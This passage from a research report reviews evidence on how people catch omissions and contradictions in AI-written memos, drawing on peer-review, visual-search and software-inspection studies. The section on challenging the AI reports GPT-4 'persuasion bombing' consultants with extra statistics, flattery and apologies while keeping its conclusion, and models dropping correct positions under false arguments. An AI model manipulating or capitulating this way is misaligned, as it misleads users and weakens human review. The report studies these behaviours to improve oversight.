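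However, it is hard to attribute the difference to users who stopped after the first answer. Users who refined their work over several exchanges were four times as likely to identify missing context as those who didn't, and refining was more common in conversations with artifacts. Users in those conversations would therefore be expected to identify more missing context.

A proper test would give reviewers tidy and untidy versions of the same memo and count the flaws they find in each. Until someone does this, the claim that polish reduces scrutiny is plausible but unproven. Anthropic's post is a small example of a polished document that contains a contradiction. Its main text dates the conversations to January 2026 and a footnote dates them to January 2025, although the acknowledgements name eleven people.

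### Length

In Glenberg and colleagues' experiment on contradictions between neighbouring sentences, adding two introductory paragraphs made students miss more of them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested length in AI-written text, but its design is weaker. The 24 participants were mostly professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. Each read 15 answers from GPT-5 to questions based on a test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct.

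Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion to the wrong one but left the analysis as it was, so the analysis supported the opposite conclusion. This makes the study a test of detecting contradictions, although Friedman and colleagues present it as a test of detecting wrong answers. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length.

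| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 13% to 42% | 28.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36% to 71% | 18.9% |
| Long | 30.7% | 17% to 49% | 20.5% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the last column, the false-alarm rate, is derived from the published accuracy on correct answers. It shows that people rejected wrong short answers no more often than correct ones, so their verdicts on short answers were no better than chance. With medium-length answers, they could clearly tell wrong from correct.

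The study is far too small to establish Friedman and colleagues' conclusion that medium length may be a "sweet spot". It has seven wrong answers in three length groups, an average of only two or three per group. A single medium-length answer with an easy question or an especially glaring contradiction could produce the peak. The statistical model allows for differences between questions, but it can't do so reliably with so few. As the researchers describe it, the model makes no similar allowance for differences between people, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

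The researchers also used only one answer per question, at whatever length GPT-5 produced, so length and subject matter changed together. Glenberg and colleagues kept the contradictory sentences the same and changed only the text before them, so their experiment is better evidence about length. The "long" answers in the newer study were also at most 150 words, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether a council memo should be two pages or six.

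Some participants' comments are more informative than the length comparison. Many wrote that the reasoning looked sound but didn't fit the conclusion, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet overall, participants tended to accept the stated conclusion. A councillor who skips to the recommendation at the end of a memo could also accept it, even if the pages before it argue for keeping the branch open.

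Length probably has two opposite effects on omissions. A longer memo has room to mention the school, so it may leave out less. But if it does leave the school out, the officer has to search more text to be sure it's missing, and the memo may also seem more thorough. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.

### Displayed reasoning

The answers in Friedman and colleagues' study all included reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of that reasoning affects review, comparing six formats on arithmetic, logic and factual problems. GPT-5 answered each problem in every format, and the researchers kept only the problems where all six answers were correct. They then planted errors in some of the reasoning, either wrong calculations or false premises (claims that contradicted the problem or an earlier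 step). Participants had to identify the step with the error or say that there was none.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller subproblems, solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, with a score for how many agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
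| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, and the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did much worse. An office that let staff vote on how an AI presents its reasoning could therefore choose a format that hides errors. A plan may reassure readers because it looks organised, even when a step in the solution is wrong.

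Lim and colleagues stress that participants also misjudged the subproblem format, which got the most votes for locating errors and for critical evaluation but had the highest false-alarm rate. This seems a little unfair, because the format also had the second-highest rate of located errors, and someone who cares more about finding errors than avoiding false alarms could reasonably choose it.

The percentages also come from few answers. Each of the 50 participants judged each format once, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit, for example, 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24. A difference of three answers is weak evidence for choosing one format over another. The larger differences in how often participants located the error are more convincing.

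The high detection rates are unlikely to carry over to a memo. The reasoning had fewer than four steps on average, and each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had just read a correct version could notice when a number changed in the next one. The officer has no correct version of the memo to compare it with. The participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, also knew that some of the reasoning might contain an error.

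Participants who thought they had found an error also had to say what kind it was. One option, a missing reasoning step, was a decoy. The researchers had planted no missing steps, so choosing it was always wrong. The study therefore can't show whether displayed reasoning helps people notice gaps. Seeing the steps from "few visitors" to "close the branch" might prompt the officer to ask where the visitors would go instead, or it might keep her attention on those steps.

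Earlier work cited by Lim and colleagues found that the reasoning a model displays may also differ from the process that produced its answer. An officer who checks the displayed reasoning can tell whether the argument is sound, but not whether the model ignored the school's letter or read it and gave it no weight.

### When the reviewer challenges the AI

If the officer suspects a problem, she may ask the model that wrote the memo about it. A study of management consultants suggests that the model's reply could make her review harder. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

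When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. When they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After still more questions, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

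The two published accounts disagree about the number of people. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them tried to check the output. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this guess, since it would average about 60 per person for 72 people but only about 18 for 244.

The research describes what the model did when people challenged it. Neither account mentions a comparison group that got neutral replies, so we can't tell how many errors the consultants would have caught without the persuasion. The research also didn't count omissions or contradictions. Downes, who reviewed the work on his website, notes that it used a 2023 model and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model's persistence is harder to condemn, because a human analyst who believed in her recommendation would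 also defend it. Reviewers should also want the model to hold its position when it is right and they are wrong.

The extra material is a problem whether or not the model is right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of an article on the same research, mentions large volumes of data and analysis that the users hadn't requested. If the officer asks about the six posts and the reply adds 20 statements to the memo's 60, the number of pairs of statements that could conflict rises from 1,770 to 3,160. The reply could also answer her question about staff so fully that she never asks about residents.

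Models can also give in too easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) examines how a user's arguments, including false ones, can lead a model to abandon its position. If the officer wrongly tells the model that the school has withdrawn its letter, it may agree, apologise and delete a correct sentence about the pupils. She therefore can't treat either a firm defence or an apology as evidence about the memo. Walsh's article advises people to check an AI's claims outside the chat, which for the officer means going back to the file.

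## How expertise, time and the rarity of errors affect detection

Going back to the file will help the officer only if she knows what a memo on a closure should contain and has time to compare the memo with the file. She also has to expect that something may be wrong, which gets harder after forty memos without a fault. Much of the evidence on expertise comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers advise a journal's editor whether to publish a paper by others in their field. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors.

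### Papers with planted errors

In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 responded. The same year, Baxt and colleagues reported sending a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. Over several months, the researchers sent them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some reviewers dropped out, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports between 418 and 522 reviewers for each paper.

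| Experiment | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | Median of 2, maximum of 5; 16% of reviewers found none |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | On average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors |

These figures pool different kinds of error, so they don't give separate detection rates for omissions and contradictions. In Baxt and colleagues' manuscript, 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, an error close to a contradiction. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers most often found a biased way of assigning participants to groups, a flaw in the study's method that a reader can see without looking for anything missing or comparing two passages. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors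 about the study's context.

The counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer who received the paper with eight errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that the covering letter with the review had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review on request. A researcher would score that as at most three out of eight, although the editor had all the advice he needed. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, objects in the same newspaper that artificial studies of peer review leave out its social context.

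Reviewers did much better at judging whole papers than at finding individual errors. On the second paper in Schroter and colleagues' experiment, reviewers without training found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors (24%), but 76% of them correctly recommended rejection. But because all three papers were poor, the experiment could not measure how often reviewers wrongly reject good ones.

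An editor can reject a paper for one fatal flaw, but the officer has to report every flaw she finds because the council wants its memo corrected.

### What expertise supplies

An expert reviewer knows what the text should contain. If the officer has worked on several closures, she may notice that the memo has no figure for ending the lease, while a newcomer would miss the omission. Expertise matters less for detecting contradictions, although familiarity with the subject can help there too. A checklist can give newcomers some of an expert's knowledge of what to look for.

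The same BMJ experiment tested whether training helps. After the first paper, the researchers gave one group of reviewers a full day of workshops and sent another group a package to study at home. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A third group got no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), has the results for the two later papers:

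| Group | Major errors found two to three months after training | Major errors found about six months after training |
|---|---|---|
| Study package | 3.14 of 9 | 3.37 of 9 |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 3.18 of 9 |
| No training | 2.13 of 9 | 2.71 of 9 |

At first, training helped reviewers find about one more major error in nine without spending longer on the paper. They may have learned what to check. The training also told them what editors wanted, so they may instead have started reporting faults that they would previously have noticed but left out.

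By the last paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more, not because the trained reviewers got worse. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the weakest of them may have stopped taking part. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67).

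Other trials of short training have been similarly discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on review quality. Training in these trials included feedback from editors and mentoring by senior reviewers, and the results varied a lot, so one method could be useful even though the average showed no effect.

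Good reviewers are hard to identify from their credentials. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most characteristics studied, including academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal or statistics, did not predict better reviews. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics reviewed better, so the evidence on long training is mixed.

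In an earlier study, Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones. The rate at which reviewers recommended acceptance correlated poorly with their ability to detect flaws. A council looking for a good reviewer would therefore do better to examine candidates' past reviews than to choose someone with a senior title or a reputation for strictness.

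These findings don't show that knowledge of the subject is useless. Schroter and colleagues deliberately chose papers on topics that apply to all areas of health care, such as medical records, so that no reviewer would be outside her field. They tested general knowledge of research methods among people who mostly had some already. The officer's knowledge of library closures is more specific and could plausibly help her much more with omissions, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

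Expertise seems to help in some related tasks. Senior radiologists caught more of the errors planted in radiology reports than a more mixed group, though both groups did well. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people whether news articles were legitimate or fake and whether a person or a language model had written them. People who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately, with a moderate correlation of 0.35. However, expertise was self-reported, and the task didn't involve finding omissions or contradictions.

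### What time supplies

With more time, a reviewer can compare the memo with the file and check it for internal contradictions. The officer could check only about 71 source sentences in ten minutes if she worked at the pace of the clinicians in the CARE study. Reading in page order, she would reach the school's letter only if it was near the front. An officer who knows which documents matter could open the consultation responses first, so expertise can partly make up for a lack of time.

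Spending more time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find most errors. In the BMJ training trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109, but they still missed about two thirds or more of the major errors. They spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier two but found slightly more errors in it. The papers differed, so this doesn't show that hurrying helps, but it suggests that time wasn't the main limit on what reviewers found.

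The closest test of how time affects the detection of contradictions used a published clinical trial report that already contained 39 in its tables and figures. Researchers approached 343 journal readers in seven countries, and 260 of them, from medical students to professors, agreed to search for the contradictions. They found an average of two each, or about 5%, and most found none.

Readers who spent longer found more errors, but the correlation was only 0.22. The correlation between errors found and the number of papers a reader had published was weaker, at 0.13. The first figure may exaggerate the effect of time, because readers decided for themselves when to stop, and those who had found a contradiction may have had more reason to keep looking than those who had found nothing. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign some reviewers ten minutes and others an hour.

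AI can also reduce the time available for each review by increasing the number of documents. If the council uses a model to produce five times as many memos and keeps the same staff, an officer who had an hour for each memo now has twelve minutes. This probably makes detection worse, but few recent studies have measured the effect.

Loth and colleagues report that people's accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row, which they attribute to mental fatigue. The finding rests on few people. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements in total, an average of 2.2 each, so if everyone made at least one, no more than 43 can have made 30 or more. Those people may also have become bored or careless rather than tired. An officer who reads many memos in a row could well get worse at it, but the finding doesn't justify a daily limit of 30, since a memo takes far longer to review than a news article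 takes to judge.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

Researchers have measured the effect of rarity mainly in visual search, where people look for an object in a picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had come to expect no tool and said "no" sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

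Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the ordinary work of a breast screening service, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a test session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, such as radiologists knowing they were being watched in the test session, but the direction matches the laboratory results.

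Some of the laboratory effect may come from people pressing the wrong key out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses on rare targets largely disappeared, which suggests that people had often seen the target just after responding. An officer who spends ten minutes on a memo has time to change her mind, but one who clears a queue by clicking "approve" may be more prone to this kind of error.

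A reviewer can also reasonably take a warning sign less seriously when errors are rare. Suppose the officer notices something odd, such as an unexplained total, in 60% of flawed memos and 10% of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 memos are flawed, she will notice something odd in 180 flawed memos and 70 sound ones, so an odd memo has a 72% chance of being flawed. If only 20 are flawed, she will notice something odd in 12 flawed memos and 98 sound ones, and the chance falls to 11%. An officer who has learned to ignore these signs will then usually be right, but she will let through all 12 flawed memos she could have caught.

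It is less certain whether people who review text respond to rarity in the same way. The contradiction tests used a far higher proportion of flawed texts than most offices would see. Two thirds of the texts in Glenberg and colleagues' experiment contained a contradiction, as did half of the documents that people read in the ContraDoc test. If rarity also makes text reviewers miss more errors, detection rates in ordinary work are lower than in those studies.

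There is some evidence that expectations affect how people review text. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, identical except for whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version with no difference. Apparently they looked harder, or more critically, at a paper whose result they liked less.

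The BMJ experiment unintentionally produced a similar situation when some reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that these reviewers either assumed the papers must be good or realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. Nobody compared how many errors the two groups found, so the evidence is only anecdotal, but it fits the idea that reviewers' effort depends on what they expect to find.

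The rarity of errors could become a bigger problem as language models improve. Suppose 300 of 1,000 memos are flawed and the officer detects half of them, so she misses 150. A better model produces only 30 flawed memos, but she now expects none and detects only 30% of them, so she misses 21. The council is much better off with the better model, even though the officer detects a smaller share of the flawed memos. But her review now lowers the share of memos that are flawed only from 3% to about 2.1%, so a manager would be mistaken to still think of it as the main safeguard.

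### What a reviewer gains or loses by raising a problem

An officer who is fairly sure that a memo is flawed may still approve it. If she sends it back and is right, the council avoids a mistake, but she may get little credit. If she is wrong, she has delayed the vote and annoyed her manager. If she approves a flawed memo, most of the harm falls on the school, perhaps months later, when few people will remember who checked it.

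Suppose a false alarm harms the officer four times as much as a correct alarm benefits her. She then gains from sending back a memo only if the chance that it is flawed is above 80% (4 ÷ (4 + 1)). Suppose also that catching a flawed memo benefits the council nine times as much as a needless check harms it. The council would then want her to send back any memo with more than a 10% chance of being flawed (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). In the earlier example, the memo with an odd total had a 72% chance of being flawed when errors were common and 11% when they were rare. The officer would approve it in both cases, although the council would want it sent back.

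The numbers are invented, and a conscientious officer will care about the school as well as her manager. But the example shows that more expertise wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because she has already noticed something odd and estimated its importance correctly.

Journals have tested one simple kind of accountability by revealing who the reviewers are. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned reviewers to be identified to authors or to stay anonymous. Identifying them had no important effect on the quality of their reviews, but it made people more likely to decline to review. In another trial, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found that blinding reviewers or revealing their identity made no editorially significant difference to quality, recommendations or time taken. Godlee's experiment with the eight errors is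 the most direct evidence, because she and her colleagues counted the errors reviewers found, and asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't help them find more.

These trials changed who knew the reviewer's name, but they didn't reward anyone for finding an error or penalise anyone for missing one. Peer reviewers usually work unpaid, whereas the officer has a manager who can affect her career. His praise for getting memos through quickly could plausibly lead her to overlook problems, and his thanks for a query that turns out to be unfounded could make her more likely to raise the next one. None of these experiments measured either effect.

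## Review practices that people can apply without AI

A manager who wants better reviews can also change the order in which the officer works, what she writes down and who else reads the memo. Researchers have tested few such practices on AI-generated analyses. Most of the evidence comes from medical journals and from software inspection, in which several people check the description of a planned program for faults before anyone builds it.

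### Listing what matters before opening the memo

Before she opens the memo, the officer lists everyone the closure could affect and everything the council should consider. She then reads the memo and marks each item on her list as covered, mentioned only in passing, or missing. If she read the memo first, its headings could influence her thinking, and she would have only her memory to compare it with.

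Asking people to list objectives without prompts isn't enough, since Bond and colleagues' students wrote down fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant. In their 2010 follow-up, Bond and colleagues found that people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when given category names to think about, or when warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to add more. Giving people sample objectives helped less.

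The officer could use both methods. After her first attempt, she could go through headings such as "can't get online", "can't travel far" and "works during opening hours". These should help more than a heading like "residents" because they make her think about how residents differ. A colleague could then tell her that she has probably missed half of the groups and ask for five more. But Bond's participants were listing their own aims, so it is only plausible that a longer list would help her find gaps in someone else's text.

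Macnamara describes a related danger in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary without new data. Researchers who use AI to extract facts from published studies may believe they have explored a whole problem when they have seen only the part the AI presented to them. This is a good reason to make the list first, although the officer's own list could give her the same false confidence.

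The list takes perhaps ten minutes, but it can produce many false alarms. If she writes down 20 groups and the memo covers six, she has 14 apparent omissions, and not all of them will be worth reporting. She can write one sentence on how the closure would harm or help each missing group, then report only those that could change a councillor's vote. Her report should mention that people without internet would have nowhere nearby to claim benefits, but probably not that the bus company would lose a few fares.

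### Committing to a view first

The officer can go further and form her own view of the closure before she sees the memo's recommendation. She reads the file, writes down which way she leans and the facts her view depends on, and sends this note to a colleague. The colleague gives her the memo only after receiving the note. This is meant to stop her from accepting a conclusion simply because it is already on the page.

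Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on simple decisions made with an AI's help. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. People in these conditions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an office that introduces such a rule will probably get complaints.

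Requiring people to make their own judgement first may also lead them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task.

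For the council, rejecting a correct point in the memo may lead to nothing worse than a needless query, so the practice could still be worthwhile. But someone other than the officer should settle the differences between her note and the memo, because she may defend what she has written. People in both experiments also had a definite answer to give. If the file never mentions residents without internet, the officer's first judgement may leave them out too, so she still needs the list.

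If the office wants the model's opinion as well as its memo, it would be sensible for the officer to appraise the file first and the model to appraise it next, without seeing her notes. Someone would then compare the two appraisals, and another person would settle the differences. Macnamara warns that a user who keeps adjusting her prompts in response to the output may be training the AI to agree with her, in which case its agreement would give the council little useful information.

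Telling the officer that she is responsible for the result may not work as a substitute. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions and less on their own.

This practice takes longer than using a list, because the officer has to read the file before the memo. If she has an hour for 200 pages, she might read only the consultation responses and the financial tables. She would find the school's letter, but she couldn't claim to have checked the rest of the file.

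### Checklists that require an answer

A checklist reminds the officer to look for things they would recognise as important but might forget to check. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested one on 119 reports of randomised trials submitted to medical journals. They recruited 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed such a report, trained them online, and gave each of them one report, a checklist tool and up to 30 minutes.

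The tool covered eight areas that a trial report should describe, such as harms to patients and how the researchers kept treatments hidden from participants. It broke each area into specific facts, and the novice had to say whether the report included each one. She also had to check whether the trial's main outcome had changed from the one in a public register, where researchers record their plans.

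Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with comments from the journals' own reviewers on the same reports. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, provided the answer key.

| Problem | Found by journals' reviewers | False alarms | Found by novices with the checklist | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area not fully reported | 20% | 23% | 86% | 39% |
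| Main outcome changed | 11% | 2% | 61% | 23% |

The detection rates and false-alarm rates in the top row are shares of areas, not of reports. The journals' reviewers raised concerns about complete areas slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so their comments on completeness were no better than chance. At these rates, if a report fell short in four of the eight areas, a novice would on average find 3.4 of them and wrongly flag 1.6 of the other four. The journal's reviewers together would find 0.8 and wrongly flag 0.9.

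The comparison was uneven. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and nobody had asked them to comment on each area, so they may have noticed gaps without mentioning them. The novices had training and a narrower task, and Chauvin and colleagues didn't randomly assign reviewers to the two methods, so we can't tell how much the checklist itself contributed. But the comparison favored the journals' reviewers in one way, because it compared one novice with all of a paper's reviewers and counted a concern if any of those reviewers raised it.

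Some of the novices' false alarms may come from the scoring. The tool counted an area as incomplete if a single fact was missing, but the experts did so only if the gap would be a real barrier to a systematic review. The officer's checklist would produce similar false alarms if it listed ten facts about the building and the councillors needed only two.

Comparing the report with the register is like opening the council's file, because a reviewer can't tell from the report alone that the outcome has changed. The intervals are consistent with the novices finding 22 of 36 changes and the journals' reviewers finding 4 of 36. Telling reviewers to open a second document and compare it with the first apparently helps a lot, though the novices still missed about two in five changes.

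Reminding reviewers to check certain items seems to do much less. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check each one. Among 243 published trial reports, authors had adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was significant.

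Speich and colleagues measured the final articles, not what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer may have ignored the email, or found a gap that the author never filled. Chauvin and colleagues' novices had to answer every question. This difference is probably important, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

Another option is to have a specialist check that reporting is complete. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly chose 12 of 24 manuscripts for a check by a researcher who knew the reporting guideline well. *Enhancing reporting through structure* cites a randomised trial as evidence that involving such an expert helps. It also notes that many journals make authors submit a completed checklist, but editors and reviewers often overlook it.

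For the library memo, the officer should therefore have to answer each checklist question with a page number or "missing". She could tick off "Have you considered costs?" without looking, but she would have to search the memo to answer "On which page is the cost of ending the lease?" A council could start with questions that past memos failed to answer and add "Which page explains what people who can't use the online service will do?" Checking ten questions might take 15 to 30 minutes. The checklist's main weakness is that it can't reveal a group that nobody thought to include. A page of completed answers may also make the memo look safer than it is.

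### Giving each reader a different job

A checklist usually gives every reviewer the same job. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested giving each reviewer a different job. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students inspected descriptions of control systems. Some teams had only a list of fault types, and others also had a checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data, another for missing or ambiguous functions, and the third for incorrect functions.

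Porter and Votta gave the task to 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a replication with almost the same title as the original study. The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team found. The researchers hadn't planted any of these faults.

| Method | Students, water-level system | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water-level system | Professionals, cruise control |
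|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of fault types only | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| A scenario for each member | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every column, even though Porter and Votta estimate that they covered only about half of the faults the checklist covered. But each average for professionals comes from just two teams. The rates also mix omissions and inconsistencies with other faults, so they don't show which kind of fault the scenarios helped people find, and they leave out false alarms.

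The checklist's poor showing seems to contradict Chauvin and colleagues' result, but a difference between the two checklists may explain this. Porter and Votta describe theirs as general questions without concrete strategies for answering them, while the medical novices had specific facts to look for and a definite answer to give for each. A council that buys or copies a checklist should look at what reviewers have to do with it.

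Reviewers can also take on the roles of people who will use the document. In 1994 and 1995, Basili, Green and colleagues asked software developers at NASA to read requirements documents as a user, a tester or a designer (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*). The user wrote a manual from the document, the designer sketched a design, and the tester wrote a test for each requirement. The tester also had to ask whether she had all the information she needed, and whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. Trying to use the text was supposed to expose both omissions and contradictions.

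The developers first reviewed two documents in their usual way. Two days later, they each learned one of the roles and reviewed two more documents. Half of the documents described everyday systems, such as a cash machine, and half described NASA's own flight software. All contained planted defects. The researchers then combined the defect lists from every possible group of three developers, though the developers never met as teams.

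| Documents and year | One reader, usual method | One reader with a role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday systems, 1994 | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| NASA software, 1994 | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| Everyday systems, 1995 | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| NASA software, 1995 | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

The gains for groups of three were statistically significant only in 1995, after Basili and colleagues had shortened the NASA documents and added training. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the roles last. The timetable also favoured the roles on the documents for everyday systems, where the gains were largest. The developers read these after the NASA documents on the first day, when they may have been tired, and before them on the last day.

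Later work gives less support to the idea that different roles find different defects. In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) assigned 30 graduate students to the three roles, ten to each. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. Even among the NASA developers in 1995, those who read the cash machine document as designers found 11 defects, and readers in other roles also found nine of them.

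*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combines the available experiments. In reviews of requirements documents, teams with assigned roles found more defects than teams with no set method, but fewer than teams with checklists. The paper also reports strong indicators of researcher bias, so the published gains may be too large.

The roles may help mainly because they give people a specific task. If so, it may help to ask each reader of the memo to produce something from it. One could draft the letter telling the branch's staff what will happen to their jobs, and would have to choose between the promise in the summary and the six posts in the table to finish it. Another could plan how the school's pupils will borrow books next term. A third could write out how someone with no internet at home would renew a benefits claim in the week after the closure.

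Someone still has to think of the resident without internet before giving a reader that role. The office could choose roles from the officer's list, or invite people the closure would affect. A person who relies on the branch's computers knows things that an officer playing her would have to guess.

Reviewing this way takes considerable time and money. In 1994, Basili and colleagues allowed up to three hours per document, although only one developer took more than two. They estimated that each developer cost at least $500 a day at 1990s salaries. Experienced developers were also more likely to return to their old habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do," so a manager can also use the drafted letter to check whether the reader did the job.

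### A separate pass for contradictions

After checking the memo for omissions, the officer reads it again only for contradictions. She copies every figure, date, commitment and definition into a table, with its page number and any unit and year that apply. She sorts the entries by subject, compares the entries within each group and adds up any totals again. Because the promise to staff and the savings figures appear side by side, she doesn't have to remember one while reading the other.

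| Subject | Entry | Another entry | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | All staff keep their jobs | "Establishment reduction, 6 posts" | Are people working in these posts? |
| Visitors | Hardly anyone uses the branch | Its visitors will justify Sunday opening elsewhere | How many people visit? |
| Meaning of "user" | Anyone who borrowed a book this year | Anyone who came in this month | Which meaning do the visitor figures use? |
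| Timing | Staff consultation starts in June | Job cuts take effect in May | Which date is wrong? |

The evidence for this practice is indirect. ContraDoc reports that its creators could confirm a contradiction when they saw the two statements highlighted, while readers without highlighting missed most contradictions. In one of Porter and Votta's scenarios, a reviewer checked each data item in a specification for consistency, but the overall results don't show how much that scenario contributed.

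The table also makes the number of comparisons manageable. If the memo's 60 statements fall into 12 subjects with five in each, there are 10 pairs per subject, so only 120 of the 1,770 possible pairs share a subject. At five seconds a pair, the officer could compare them in ten minutes. Copying the 60 entries at 20 seconds each would take another 20 minutes, so the whole pass would take about half an hour. A long financial report could take most of a day, and she might then limit the table to the statements that support the recommendation.

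Sorting statements by subject can hide a contradiction, because if the reviewer files the promise under "staff" and the six job cuts under "savings", she may never compare them. She should enter each statement under every subject it touches and translate jargon as she copies it, so that "establishment reduction" becomes "six jobs cut". Arguments are harder because the assumption that matters may not appear in the text. She can write the second row of the table only if she asks what each argument assumes about visitor numbers.

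She should also write down a question about the contradiction instead of resolving it herself. Two different visitor totals may refer to different years, in which case the memo needs only a clearer label. If she decides that the six posts must be vacant and moves on, she has used the table to explain away the contradiction.

### What more reviewers can add

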